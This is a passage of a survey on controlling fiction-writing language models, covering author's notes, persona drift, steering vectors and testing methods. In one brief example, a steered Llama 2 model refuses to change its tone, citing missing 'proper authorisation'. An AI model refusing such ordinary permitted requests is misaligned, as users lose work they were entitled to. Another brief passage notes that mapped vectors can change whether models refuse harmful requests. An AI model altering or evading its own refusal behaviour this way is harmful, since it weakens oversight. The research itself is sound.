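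Moving the instruction to the end made both models follow it more often when instructions conflicted. In these conflicts, gpt-oss followed a developer message sent last about 88 percent of the time, but followed the same words in a user message at the same point only 54 to 63 percent of the time. Role and position therefore both matter on that model, which supports NovelAI's practice of sending the author's note as a late system message. On Qwen 3, sending the instruction last raised the rate at which the model followed it by 20 to 48 percentage points, though the rate exceeded 50 percent in only three of ten configurations.

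Within a single message, by contrast, replies followed the first of two conflicting lines 72 to 95 percent of the time. If a player's AI Instructions contradict themselves, the model will probably follow the earlier line. It is also unlikely to point out the contradiction, since at most 3 percent of replies in any configuration flagged a conflict or hedged.

One of the study's more surprising results may not apply to fiction. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an instruction sent first worked less well in the system message than in a labelled user message, on every model. This could be because chat templates put tool descriptions in or near the system message. The drop did not appear in the formatting tasks, which had no such tools and are closer to asking for a style of prose. Even so, the instructions were mostly one line long, and none asked for a story.

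### Too many rules

Models can fail to follow a system prompt even when no instructions conflict. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game based on *Monkey Island* and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under a certain condition. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their success rates approached zero as the number grew. The test involved no long conversation history and no user trying to trick the model. The real system prompts the researchers collected averaged 5.1 rules each.

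A list of banned words also made their other tests much harder. The older tools have a clear advantage at banning words, because a token ban takes effect however many other rules the model has to follow.

The reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4o, particularly when it had to find a relevant rule among irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B improved with extra training on good and bad replies to realistic system prompts, and then did better than GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark. Classifier-free guidance improved the original Llama model but did little for the retrained one, which fits the earlier finding that guidance sometimes has no effect.

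### Instruction drift

Models also follow instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. The best-known early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French." Within eight rounds, the tested copy followed its own prompt much less and had begun to follow the other copy's.

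Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention was shifting away from the system prompt. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. They likened a language model continuing a text to a chatbot writing one long reply. If they are right, a story that the tool sends as one continuous assistant message should drift less than a game in which the player types every few lines. None of these studies tested this. The evidence on attention is also mixed, because Li and colleagues' method of forcing more attention onto the system prompt helped in their own tests but did little in tests by Mu and colleagues.

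Models still drift during long conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept to constraints from real conversations over 50 turns, and accuracy fell in every version of the test. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises its results as a drop of more than 11 percent with a single constraint and more than 38 percent with several at once. Replacing a constraint partway through returned accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster.

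Characters may be easier to maintain in fiction than in most other uses. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that characters faded more slowly when the conversation was about the character than when the model had a task to complete. As the characters faded, the models returned to their normal behaviour rather than becoming incoherent, so Tom would start to sound like a polite assistant. Even so, in *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play, the best system first broke character after about 10 turns on average, in conversations that averaged 22.

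Findings differ on whether drift ever stops. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1 and found that the gap levelled off. However, its controlled test lasted only eight turns, and later studies found that performance was still falling after 28 or 50. The studies also used different measures, and a model's probabilities can stay the same distance from GPT-4.1's while a character it plays slowly loses his personality.

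### Repeating the instruction near the end

If drift happens because the instruction is far away, a tool can send it again, as an author's note does. Several of these studies tested this. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt before user messages was the most effective of their three methods in later turns, though it used a lot of context. Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap from GPT-4.1 by up to 30 percent, although drift later resumed on some models. *Instruction Capacity* describes an earlier study in which repeating a long instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent.

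Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the hobbyists' practice in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. At certain points, the researchers inserted a reminder for the student's next reply, then removed it so that reminders did not pile up in the context. An author's note works the same way, except that it is reinserted for every reply.

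Four judge models scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. The last column shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline from turn 8 onward.

| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences: remember your persona | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The whole persona again | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| New instruction about what was missing | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

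Repetition clearly helped, but none of the reminders stopped the drift. The first two kinds of reminder appeared three times on a fixed schedule. Adding a reminder only after the character had drifted did not work better overall, perhaps because the conversation already contained some of the drift.

The effect also wore off quickly. With the whole persona as the reminder, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the four turns after a reminder and fell by 5.2 over four turns without one. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it includes the steep drop at the start, before any reminders. Still, the results suggest that a reminder should be present for every reply, as an author's note is. The researchers did not test this, but they did try five reminders instead of three, which improved the results only slightly.

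In the most successful method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the original persona and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. In Mara's story, the equivalent would be to notice that Tom has started lying smoothly and write, "Tom's next lie should fall apart when Mara asks about the money." The method's success supports the hobbyists' advice to write notes for the current scene and change them often. But the 87 percent figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the model writing the corrections could see the student's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used, whereas a story has no such checklist.

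Making an instruction more prominent can lead a model to write about the instruction itself. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) increased small Qwen models' attention to a system prompt asking for French. In the smallest model, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31 to 94 percent. In a slightly larger one, however, the share of outputs that ended up talking about the instruction rose from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. Much of that was filler after the story had ended, since the test forced the model to keep writing. AI Dungeon warns of a similar problem when an author's note is too long.

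Steering puts no instruction in the text, so it may avoid some of this. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained steering method over ten-turn conversations. When the researchers specified a concept only once, steering preserved it better than a prompt did, although steering's effect also weakened over time.

### What instruction tuning costs

The models that follow instructions best tend to write less varied text. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models with aligned versions, which are trained to be helpful and safe. The base models were better at picking random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, and writing creatively. The aligned versions picked 7 too often, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and wrote pleasant but less original text. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to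 do worse on these tasks.

The mathematics of training with human ratings suggests one reason. This training usually rewards a model for highly rated text and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result is:

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here p(y) is the original probability of text y, r(y) is its rating, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is the same as for a phrase bias, but it applies to a whole passage.

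Suppose a base model opens a ghost story with a storm 50 percent of the time, a letter 30 percent and a locked room 20 percent. Raters like all three but give them scores of 1, 2 and 3. If β is 0.5, the probabilities become about 4, 16 and 80 percent. The model has nearly stopped using the storm, even though raters liked it. If a writer asks for two openings, the chance that both are the same kind rises from 38 to 67 percent. The same process could make a model overuse a phrase that raters slightly prefer, which may partly explain why so many models share the stock phrases that people try to ban.

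Chat templates, as well as training, can make a model's output less varied. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that they significantly reduce the variety of meanings and topics in an instruction-tuned model's output, compared with a simpler prompt. Its measurements cover individual replies, so they do not show whether whole plots become more alike. Still, the role markers that give a system prompt its authority may also make a writer's stories more predictable.

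The simplest remedy is to use less of the template. A writer can replace the request for a story with the story's first paragraph and see whether the model gives more varied continuations. NovelAI partly does this by presenting the existing story as the model's own reply, but it keeps the template's markers. According to *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, NovelAI also applies its own list of phrase biases to the model by default.

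NovelAI's other remedy is more training on stories. The company says Xialong's retries and character names are more varied, but gives no figures. Subscribers can also use GLM-4.6, so they could easily compare the two models by giving each the same opening a hundred times and counting the different names. Xialong may produce more, but NovelAI's documentation describes no system prompt for it, so its users would lose one of the controls that came with instruction tuning.

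## Moving a control to another model and combining controls

Whether a control still works after a change of model depends on where it acts. For example, a NovelAI subscriber who switches from GLM-4.6 to Xialong can keep a lorebook but loses the system prompt. The table below mostly follows from how each control works, and the experiments described after it concern only the last two rows.

| Control | What must match | What can go wrong |
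|---|---|---|
| Notes, memory and lorebook entries | Nothing | The same text has a stronger, weaker or different effect |
| System prompts | Training to follow instructions in that slot | A base model continues the instructions as part of the story |
| Tags | The labels in the training data | The label becomes ordinary text in brackets |
| Bans and biases stored as token numbers | The tokenizer | The tool blocks or favours unrelated words |
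| Bans and biases stored as text | Nothing, if the tool converts the text again | Words split into different tokens, and a bias may need a new value |
| Soft prompts | The length of the vectors, and usually the model itself | The tool rejects the file, or the vectors are meaningless |
| Control vectors | The length of the vectors and the layer, and usually the model or a close relative | The tool rejects the file, or the vector has an unrelated effect |

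A module needs more than matching dimensions to work in another model. Sigurd and Llama 3.1 8B both use 4,096 numbers per token, so the vectors in a Sigurd module would fit into Llama. But training gives those numbers different meanings in each model, so the module would probably act as noise in Llama.

The safest thing to keep is the text used to make a control. NovelAI advised module makers to save their training data so that they could make modules for future models. The pairs of passages used to make a control vector are worth saving for the same reason. Making a new vector with repeng is quick, so a hobbyist who still has the passages has little reason to convert the old one.

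### Converting a soft prompt

Researchers have tried conversion anyway, starting with soft prompts. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) moved soft prompts from RoBERTa-large, with 330 million parameters, to T5-XXL, with 11 billion. The converter, a small two-layer neural network, took all the vectors of a RoBERTa prompt as one long list and produced a prompt with the dimensions T5 needed.

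They trained it in two ways. The first made the converted prompt as close as possible to one trained on T5 for the same task. This worked for that task and fell to chance on nearly all the others. The second put the converted prompt into T5 and adjusted the converter until T5 did the task well. These are the accuracies for a converter trained the second way, using only laptop reviews:

| Task for T5 | Random prompt | Converted prompt | Prompt trained on T5 |
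|---|---|---|---|
| Judging restaurant reviews | 17.0 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Judging film reviews | 49.7 | 82.9 | 96.5 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 31.8 | 32.4 | 90.5 |

The converter worked on other kinds of review but was useless for a different kind of task. Converted prompts also gave further training a head start. On 10 of 13 tasks, T5 reached its usual accuracy sooner than when training started from scratch, in one case 19 times sooner. These models are old and the tasks have short answers, so the results are weak evidence of whether a converter trained on one ghost-story module could handle a comedy.

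### Mapping a vector into another model

Later studies have mostly moved steering vectors, often with a simpler kind of converter. The researchers run the same text through models A and B, record the activations, and fit a matrix M and an offset b so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels when M converts both. The vector for model B is therefore M v, and the researchers choose a strength that suits that model.

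In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted such a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For base models, they used ten million tokens of general text. In one example, the larger model normally continued a sentence ending "one day you" by writing about having a new religion. With a vector for dogs mapped from the smaller model, it wrote "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" In a test of whether the model refused harmful requests, a mapped vector worked as well as one made on the larger model, though each average covered only 15 responses.

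Bello and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mainly used a nonlinear converter and had mixed or negative results with linear maps. Oozeer and colleagues trained their converter on the same data they used to make the vectors, while Bello and colleagues used general text. A map fitted on general text is more useful to a hobbyist because they could fit it once and use it to convert any number of vectors.

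A good average can hide individual failures. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took vectors that change the language of a reply and moved them between the same two Gemma models. Some worked about as well as the target model's own vectors, while others barely worked. Vectors for more common languages tended to do better. Vectors for following format instructions gave weaker results.

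A control can transfer between models of very different sizes. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from Qwen3-1.7B that made the model reason more briefly and with fewer paragraphs of doubt. The direction had the same effect when mapped into larger Qwen3 models, at every size tested up to 235 billion parameters. Its strength had to be tuned separately for each model, so a hobbyist could not just copy the old setting.

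All these pairs of models come from a single family and share a tokenizer. Bello and colleagues saw different tokenizers as a major obstacle to moving vectors between families. If "goblin" is one token in one model and three in another, the two models' activations do not match token for token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing activations only at the last token of each text. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved vectors for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to each of the others.

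The mapped vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own vectors. The comparison is fair because Sadeghi and Becker set the strengths so that both vectors disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. A third vector, which made models more likely to admit not knowing an answer, kept 30 to 79 percent of its effect. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

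Directions that only detect a concept transferred better, keeping 81 to 91 percent of their performance above chance. Some of that advantage arises because the detection scores were close to the maximum, where differences look small. Still, the result suggests that if a user moved Lee and colleagues' conditional rule to another model, the part that recognises a harmful request might work better than the part that makes the model refuse.

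### Between a base model and its tuned version

A base model and its instruction-tuned version usually have the same dimensions, so a user can try the same vector in both without mapping it from one to the other. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this with vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve performance in mathematics. The table shows the improvement from the transferred vectors as a share of the improvement from the receiving model's own vectors.

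| Model | Base vectors in the tuned model | Tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 28% |

In all three cases, the vectors worked better when moved from the base model to the tuned one. However, vectors from a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in mathematics made the instruction-tuned version worse, even though the two models are closely related.

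*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a more extreme difference. A vector made from a base model's activations caused its reasoning-tuned version to backtrack (reconsider an earlier step) about as well as a vector made from the tuned model did. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model evidently had the direction already, but the model learned to backtrack in response to it only during reasoning tuning.

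These results suggest that a vector for tension made on GPT-J has a reasonable chance of working in Janeway-6B, GPT-J's story-tuned version. A vector made on Janeway might have less effect in GPT-J. None of these studies tested fiction, and a vector for a mood might transfer differently from one for mathematics or backtracking, which are skills that tuning deliberately strengthens.

Sometimes a word in the prompt can replace a steering vector. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The vector for Llama 3.1 8B favoured "Step" and had a weaker effect. A user can type either word into any model, but the best choice depends on the model.

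### How examples and a vector add up

Writers often use several controls at once, such as a steering vector in a story that already contains many examples of the desired style. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both change a model's "belief" in a concept, meaning the probability the model gives it. The vector changes the starting probability, and the examples supply evidence for the concept.

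In probability theory, the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence give the final odds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition:

log-odds = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no control, m is the strength of the vector and a is its effect per unit of strength. N is the number of examples in the context, and γ sets how much they count. When α is between 0 and 1, the exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before.

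Suppose Tom must either lie or tell the truth, and the log-odds that he lies are −4. A dishonesty vector adds 2 to the log-odds, and n earlier lies in the story add √n if γ = 1 and α = 0.5 in the formula.

| Controls | Log-odds | Chance that Tom lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 2% |
| Vector | −4 + 2 = −2 | 12% |
| Four earlier lies | −4 + 2 = −2 | 12% |
| Vector and four earlier lies | −4 + 2 + 2 = 0 | 50% |
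| Vector and 16 earlier lies | −4 + 2 + 4 = 2 | 88% |

Each control alone raises the chance by about 10 percentage points, but together they raise it by 48. Without the vector, Tom would need 16 earlier lies to reach 50 percent. In a long story, then, a vector that seems mild in the first chapter may become too strong once the story contains enough examples of the behavior it encourages.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of personality questions, such as whether the model would make a given narcissistic statement. They gave the model up to 128 example answers and varied the strength of the vector. At strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour. The results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

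The formula fails when the vector is too strong. On Llama-3.1-8B, it held for strengths between −3 and 3 with three of the personalities, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 with the other two. At extreme strengths, the model's answers became close to random, however many examples it had. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

Most of the tests used yes-or-no questions, but a story can continue in thousands of ways. The formula also predicts only whether the concept appears, so a writer could not use it to foresee the loss of coherence that Heyman and Vandeputte saw when they added steering to a prompt.

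### Several vectors at once

Bigelow and colleagues combined examples with one vector but did not test two vectors together. The effect of combining two vectors is harder to predict because they can overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between vectors for different tones at one layer. The similarity was 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors and −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors.

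If two vectors have length 1, adding the second changes the push in the direction of the first from 1 to 1 plus their cosine similarity. At that length, adding the empathetic vector to the casual one raises the push toward casual to 1.46, while adding the expert vector to the concise one lowers the push toward concise to 0.55. *ORBIT* also found that vectors differed in length, so the longest could dominate the sum, and that which vector was longest changed from layer to layer.

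These figures help to explain the hobbyists' rules. For two vectors, jukofyork advises reducing each weight to between 0.5 and 0.71. That lowers the casual push from 1.46 to between 0.73 and 1.04, which is about right. But it also lowers the concise push from 0.55 to between 0.28 and 0.39, when the user may need to raise it. The rule prevents too strong a push when vectors reinforce each other, but it weakens the push further when they partly cancel.

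An early set of creative-writing vectors also came with a warning not to load both ends of the same axis. Doing so is the extreme case of cancellation, since optimism and pessimism vectors of equal length and opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −1) sum to zero. A writer who wants both moods in a story would do better to switch between the vectors from scene to scene.

Researchers have tried to remove the overlap before adding the vectors. One method in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) subtracts from the second vector whatever part of it points along the first:

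v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁) v̂₁

Here v̂₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1. With the casual and empathetic vectors, this would stop the empathetic vector from making the text more casual. But it may also make the empathetic vector less effective, if part of sounding empathetic is sounding informal.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors without this correction also works reliably for different attributes, including language and conciseness, if each vector is applied at the right layer and strength. It suggests that poor choices of layer and strength caused some of the earlier failures. Language and conciseness may also be easier to combine than two tones of voice, because writing in French doesn't conflict with being brief. A sensible approach is to tune each vector alone, then check whether both effects remain when the vectors are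 combined.

### Tags and modules

Module makers had a similar rule. They recommended trying a finished module in an existing scenario and changing the tags if necessary, because some tags interacted poorly with the module. They did not say which tags caused trouble or why. A comedy tag might counteract a module trained on ghost stories, while a horror tag might add to the module's effect and produce far more horror than the writer wanted.

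The additive account gives a rough way to tell whether two controls interfere with each other or just add up. Suppose ghosts appear in 10 percent of passages with neither control, and in 25 percent with either the tag or the module alone. Each control then triples the odds of a ghost, from 1:9 to 1:3. If their effects add in log-odds, using both should triple the odds again, to 1:1, and ghosts should appear in half the passages. If ghosts appeared in only 30 percent of a few hundred passages, the tag and the module would be interfering with each other, even though ghosts were more common than with either one alone.

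## How hobbyists and researchers tested their controls

Hobbyists typically tested a control by adding a tag or a note, regenerating the latest passage a few times, and deciding whether the story had improved. Few ever ran a slower test, such as counting the ghosts in a few hundred passages. Users shared successful tricks in guides and chat servers, where others copied them.

### Retries, blank pages and viewers

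Regenerating a passage is a sensible first test because the rest of the story stays the same. Module makers also tried a new module on a page that was blank except for three asterisks, then on some one-sentence openings, and then in an existing scenario. The module's influence is easy to see on the blank page because the model has no other style to imitate. The scenario is a harder test because the model also imitates the style of the existing text.

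Users could also check the context viewer to see whether a note had reached the model. Some tools also list the most likely next tokens with their probabilities. If the story so far ends with "Mara reached for the" and the chance of "knife" is 30 percent with a note and 5 percent without it, the user can see the note's effect in seconds instead of after dozens of retries. But the list covers only one token, so it can't show whether a note builds tension over several paragraphs.

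Hobbyists had some advantages over researchers. They spent hours in a single story, so they noticed problems that seldom show up in one short reply, such as notes that made the plot repeat itself. They also quickly noticed stock phrases and built tools to remove them. Thousands of people tried the same features on different kinds of story, and each attempt took only seconds.

In *AID-World-Info-research-sheet*, an archive of players' advice about AI Dungeon, valahraban recalls that Latitude did a poor job of teaching users how language models work. Players built their understanding "in reverse with little guidance", and valahraban warns that some of their essays may look strange or inaccurate to professionals. Someone working backwards from a model's output can find a trick that works but misunderstand why. This matters when the model changes, because the reason a trick works determines whether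 it will keep working.

### Why a useless tag can seem to work

NovelAI encourages users to experiment with square brackets but tells them to "beware of the placebo effect". Someone who has just added a tag for tension will look for tension in the next passage and is likely to find some, even if the tag did nothing. Hobbyists almost always knew which passages had the tag, so their tests were open to this effect.

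Retries can also make a useless tag appear to work. Suppose 30 percent of passages are tense with or without the tag. A user who adds the tag and generates up to five passages, stopping at the first tense one, has an 83 percent chance of getting a tense passage (1 − 0.7⁵). A fair comparison would allow the untagged story five attempts as well.

Sharing results adds more selection. If half of all passages are tense anyway and 100 users each generate five passages with a tag that has no effect, about three users will get five tense passages. Those three have the best reason to recommend the tag, and the other 97 may not post anything.

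Conflicting advice could therefore go unresolved for a long time. One user who condensed OccultSage's guide to modules doubted its warning against full coverage, and reported good results from going through 6 MB of text three times. Neither gave a side-by-side comparison, so a reader can't tell who is right.

The models also changed. When Latitude announced Dragon, it mentioned A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results. Latitude could therefore run controlled comparisons that its players could not. A player in such a test might have thought a new note caused an improvement that came from a new model.

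### Asking a character to explain the steps

The players' best-known discovery was that Dragon could solve simple arithmetic problems, such as multiplication, if they set up a fictional dialogue and had a character work through the problem step by step. Without this setup, both Dragon and GPT-3 failed most such problems. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who documented early experiments with GPT-3, dates the discovery to July 2020.

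Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists early examples from 4chan, an anonymous forum. In one, players talked to Holo, a wolf deity from the *Spice and Wolf* novels. Another used Lilly, a character from the game *Katawa Shoujo*. The directory also lists Reisner's article about the discovery, published in The Atlantic in April 2026. According to Lara Translate's summary of that article, *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, one player thought it made sense that people had to talk to the model like a person because it was based on human language.

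A more mechanical explanation is that the steps become part of the context. If a character has to multiply 17 by 24 and answer at once, the model must produce 408 without any intermediate results. If the character first works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the context.

Soon afterwards, Zach Robertson, a computer enthusiast, published a post on "amplifying" GPT-3 by dividing problems into steps. Robertson added up a list of numbers in AI Dungeon, using one session to pick out the first number in the list and another to keep a running total. The post was unusually careful for its time: it linked to the sessions, marked which text was the human's, and reported that Robertson had regenerated two answers in the full run.

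Even so, the post showed only that the method could work. One reader pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a muddled answer. Robertson replied that the reader might have given up too early, because a user could correct the model and carry on. Another reader worried that people would share the examples in which the human's contribution was hardest to see. The objection is serious because a player who keeps correcting a character until the sum is right may be supplying the answer. Other attempts failed outright. One user offered characters $1,000 to learn to balance parentheses, and the game mostly generated text saying that somebody had written the correct answer on a blackboard.

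### From noticing to measuring

Researchers reached the same idea in other ways. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes earlier work on "scratchpads", in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mostly for computer programs. The best-known measurements are from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022), which tested five families of models on five sets of maths problems.

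They gave each model a few solved problems, usually eight, followed by a new one, and compared examples that had only answers with examples that also showed the steps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, including the steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that needed only one step, it helped very little or did harm. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. This fits the early users' experience, since Gwern describes the ability as one that GPT-3 had and GPT-2 lacked.

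Wei and colleagues also tested other explanations by changing what the model wrote:

| What the model wrote | Explanation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A row of dots, then the answer | Extra tokens give the model more computation | About the same as no steps |
| The answer, then the steps | The examples help the model recall relevant knowledge | About the same as no steps |
| An equation, then the answer | The equation alone is enough | Little help on GSM8K, some on easier problems |

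The row of dots was in effect a placebo because it added length without reasoning. The researchers then had three people write the steps in their own words, and all three versions did much better than examples with no steps. The method therefore did not depend on one person's skill at writing prompts. No player could have shown this by posting a successful session.

The players' technique differed slightly from the one the researchers measured, because the players asked a character to explain without giving any solved examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" is closer to what the players did, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as enough to make a model write out its reasoning.

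Developers have since trained models to break problems into steps. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who explains that models learn to do this by training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

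The players deserve credit for noticing the technique early, while Wei and colleagues established how much it helped, with which models, and which explanations were wrong. Arithmetic also made the players' job easier, because anyone can check whether 17 × 24 is 408, which left little room for wishful thinking. There is no correct answer against which to check a tense scene.

### Measuring a shift in personality

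In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues measured how far a system prompt could change a model's persona. They gave the model one or more principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." Then they showed it other statements and asked whether it would say them. They also asked without giving it any principles, to find its usual behaviour.

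Their index is roughly the change in how often a model shows a trait, as a fraction of the full range from never to always. If a model gives conscientious answers 70 percent of the time by default and 85 percent of the time with a principle, it scores about 0.15. It could score at most 0.30, because it started at 70 percent. Likewise, a tag can seem weak only because the model already writes that way. With a single principle, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from one. Adding principles usually strengthened the effect.

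The measure depends on yes-or-no answers, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that these may be a poor guide to what a model writes freely. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people change it. The model authorised a change to a more formal tone when the question was multiple-choice, but when asked the same question without the choices, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

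Pres and colleagues therefore recommend testing a control in the kind of text where people will use it, and comparing the result with the unsteered model. They also want tests to allow comparisons between behaviours and to take account of token probabilities, because a single output can be misleading. In one test, they used a vector meant to make the model short-sighted. The question offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and the reply began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". These were the chances of the next word:

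| Next word | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| latter | 31% | 39% |
| option | 39% | 3% |
| wait | 14% | Not in the top ten |
| immediate | Not in the top ten | 39% |
| shorter or short | Not in the top ten | 16% |

With the vector applied, "immediate", "shorter" and "short" together had a 55 percent chance, but the model happened to produce "latter", the option to wait. From that passage alone, the vector seemed to have failed. A hobbyist who looked at the list of likely tokens would have caught the mistake.

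### Overshoot and side effects

A writer also needs to know whether a control went too far and what else it changed. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both. They score a text on several properties, each from 0 to 1, and treat the scores as a point in space. If z₀ is the original text, z* is what the user wants and ẑ is what the model writes, then:

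steering error = |z* − ẑ|

miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ) · u| / |z* − z₀|

side effects = |(z* − ẑ) − ((z* − ẑ) · u) u| / |ẑ − z₀|

Here u is the requested change scaled to length 1. Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot along u, as a share of the requested change. The third measure, which the researchers call orthogonality, is the unrequested change as a share of the total change.

Suppose a passage about Mara scores 0.2 for tension and 0.5 for sentence length. The writer wants to raise tension to 0.6 without changing sentence length, and the model's rewrite scores 0.5 and 0.1. Tension rose by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and a reader who judged only the tension would call this a success. But sentence length also fell by 0.4, which makes the total movement √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the side-effects score 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

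Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of words and length. Larger models were better at making a change of the right size, but side effects remained large. The best median side-effects score from a single attempt was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, that model tended to make the text more formal too. More detailed prompts helped with the size of the change but did not solve the problem of side effects.

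Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. The best of four rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Hobbyists do something similar when they regenerate a passage and keep the version they like. Because the user's choice accounts for much of the result, retries are a good way to control a story but a bad way to test whether a tag works.

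A model can do well on the side-effects measure by changing nothing. In a simpler version of the task, Llama 3.1 8B copied the original text in 13 percent of cases. Users should therefore look at all three numbers together.

### Judges and short prompts

Chang and colleagues chose properties that a fixed formula can score, such as word count, so that they could trust the scores. No such formula exists for tension, so researchers often have a language model judge it, and the model's preferences affect the result. Latitude's 2021 post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes an early case, in which bots that commented on a text before scoring it developed distinct personalities when they were optimised to evaluate text. A judge may also favour whichever passage it receives first. Gwern's directory lists a 2026 benchmark by Mazir that checks whether model judges still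 prefer the same version of a story when the two versions swap places.

Most of these tests are also very short. Both Chang and colleagues and Miehling and colleagues used single requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) did too, trying to control one concept at a time, and found that methods did worse as the goal became more specific. These tests are far from the situation of a writer who wants Tom to lie badly about money in chapter six, with two modules and a note already active. Hobbyists had plenty of experience with that kind of story but seldom had a control group.

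### A blind test of an author's note

A blind comparison could combine the two approaches. Suppose a writer wants to know whether the note `[ Style: tense, sensory ]` makes passages more tense:

1. The writer collects openings from many different stories, each several paragraphs long.
2. For each opening, the model writes one passage with the note and one without it, with the same settings. The writer keeps the first result every time.
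3. A friend or a script removes the labels and shuffles the order within each pair.
4. A reader picks the tenser passage in each pair and must always choose one.
5. The writer reveals the labels and counts how often the reader chose the passage with the note.

If the note does nothing, the reader should choose its passage about half the time. Suppose the true rate is 60 percent. The writer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect when there is none. The number of pairs needed is about:

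n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

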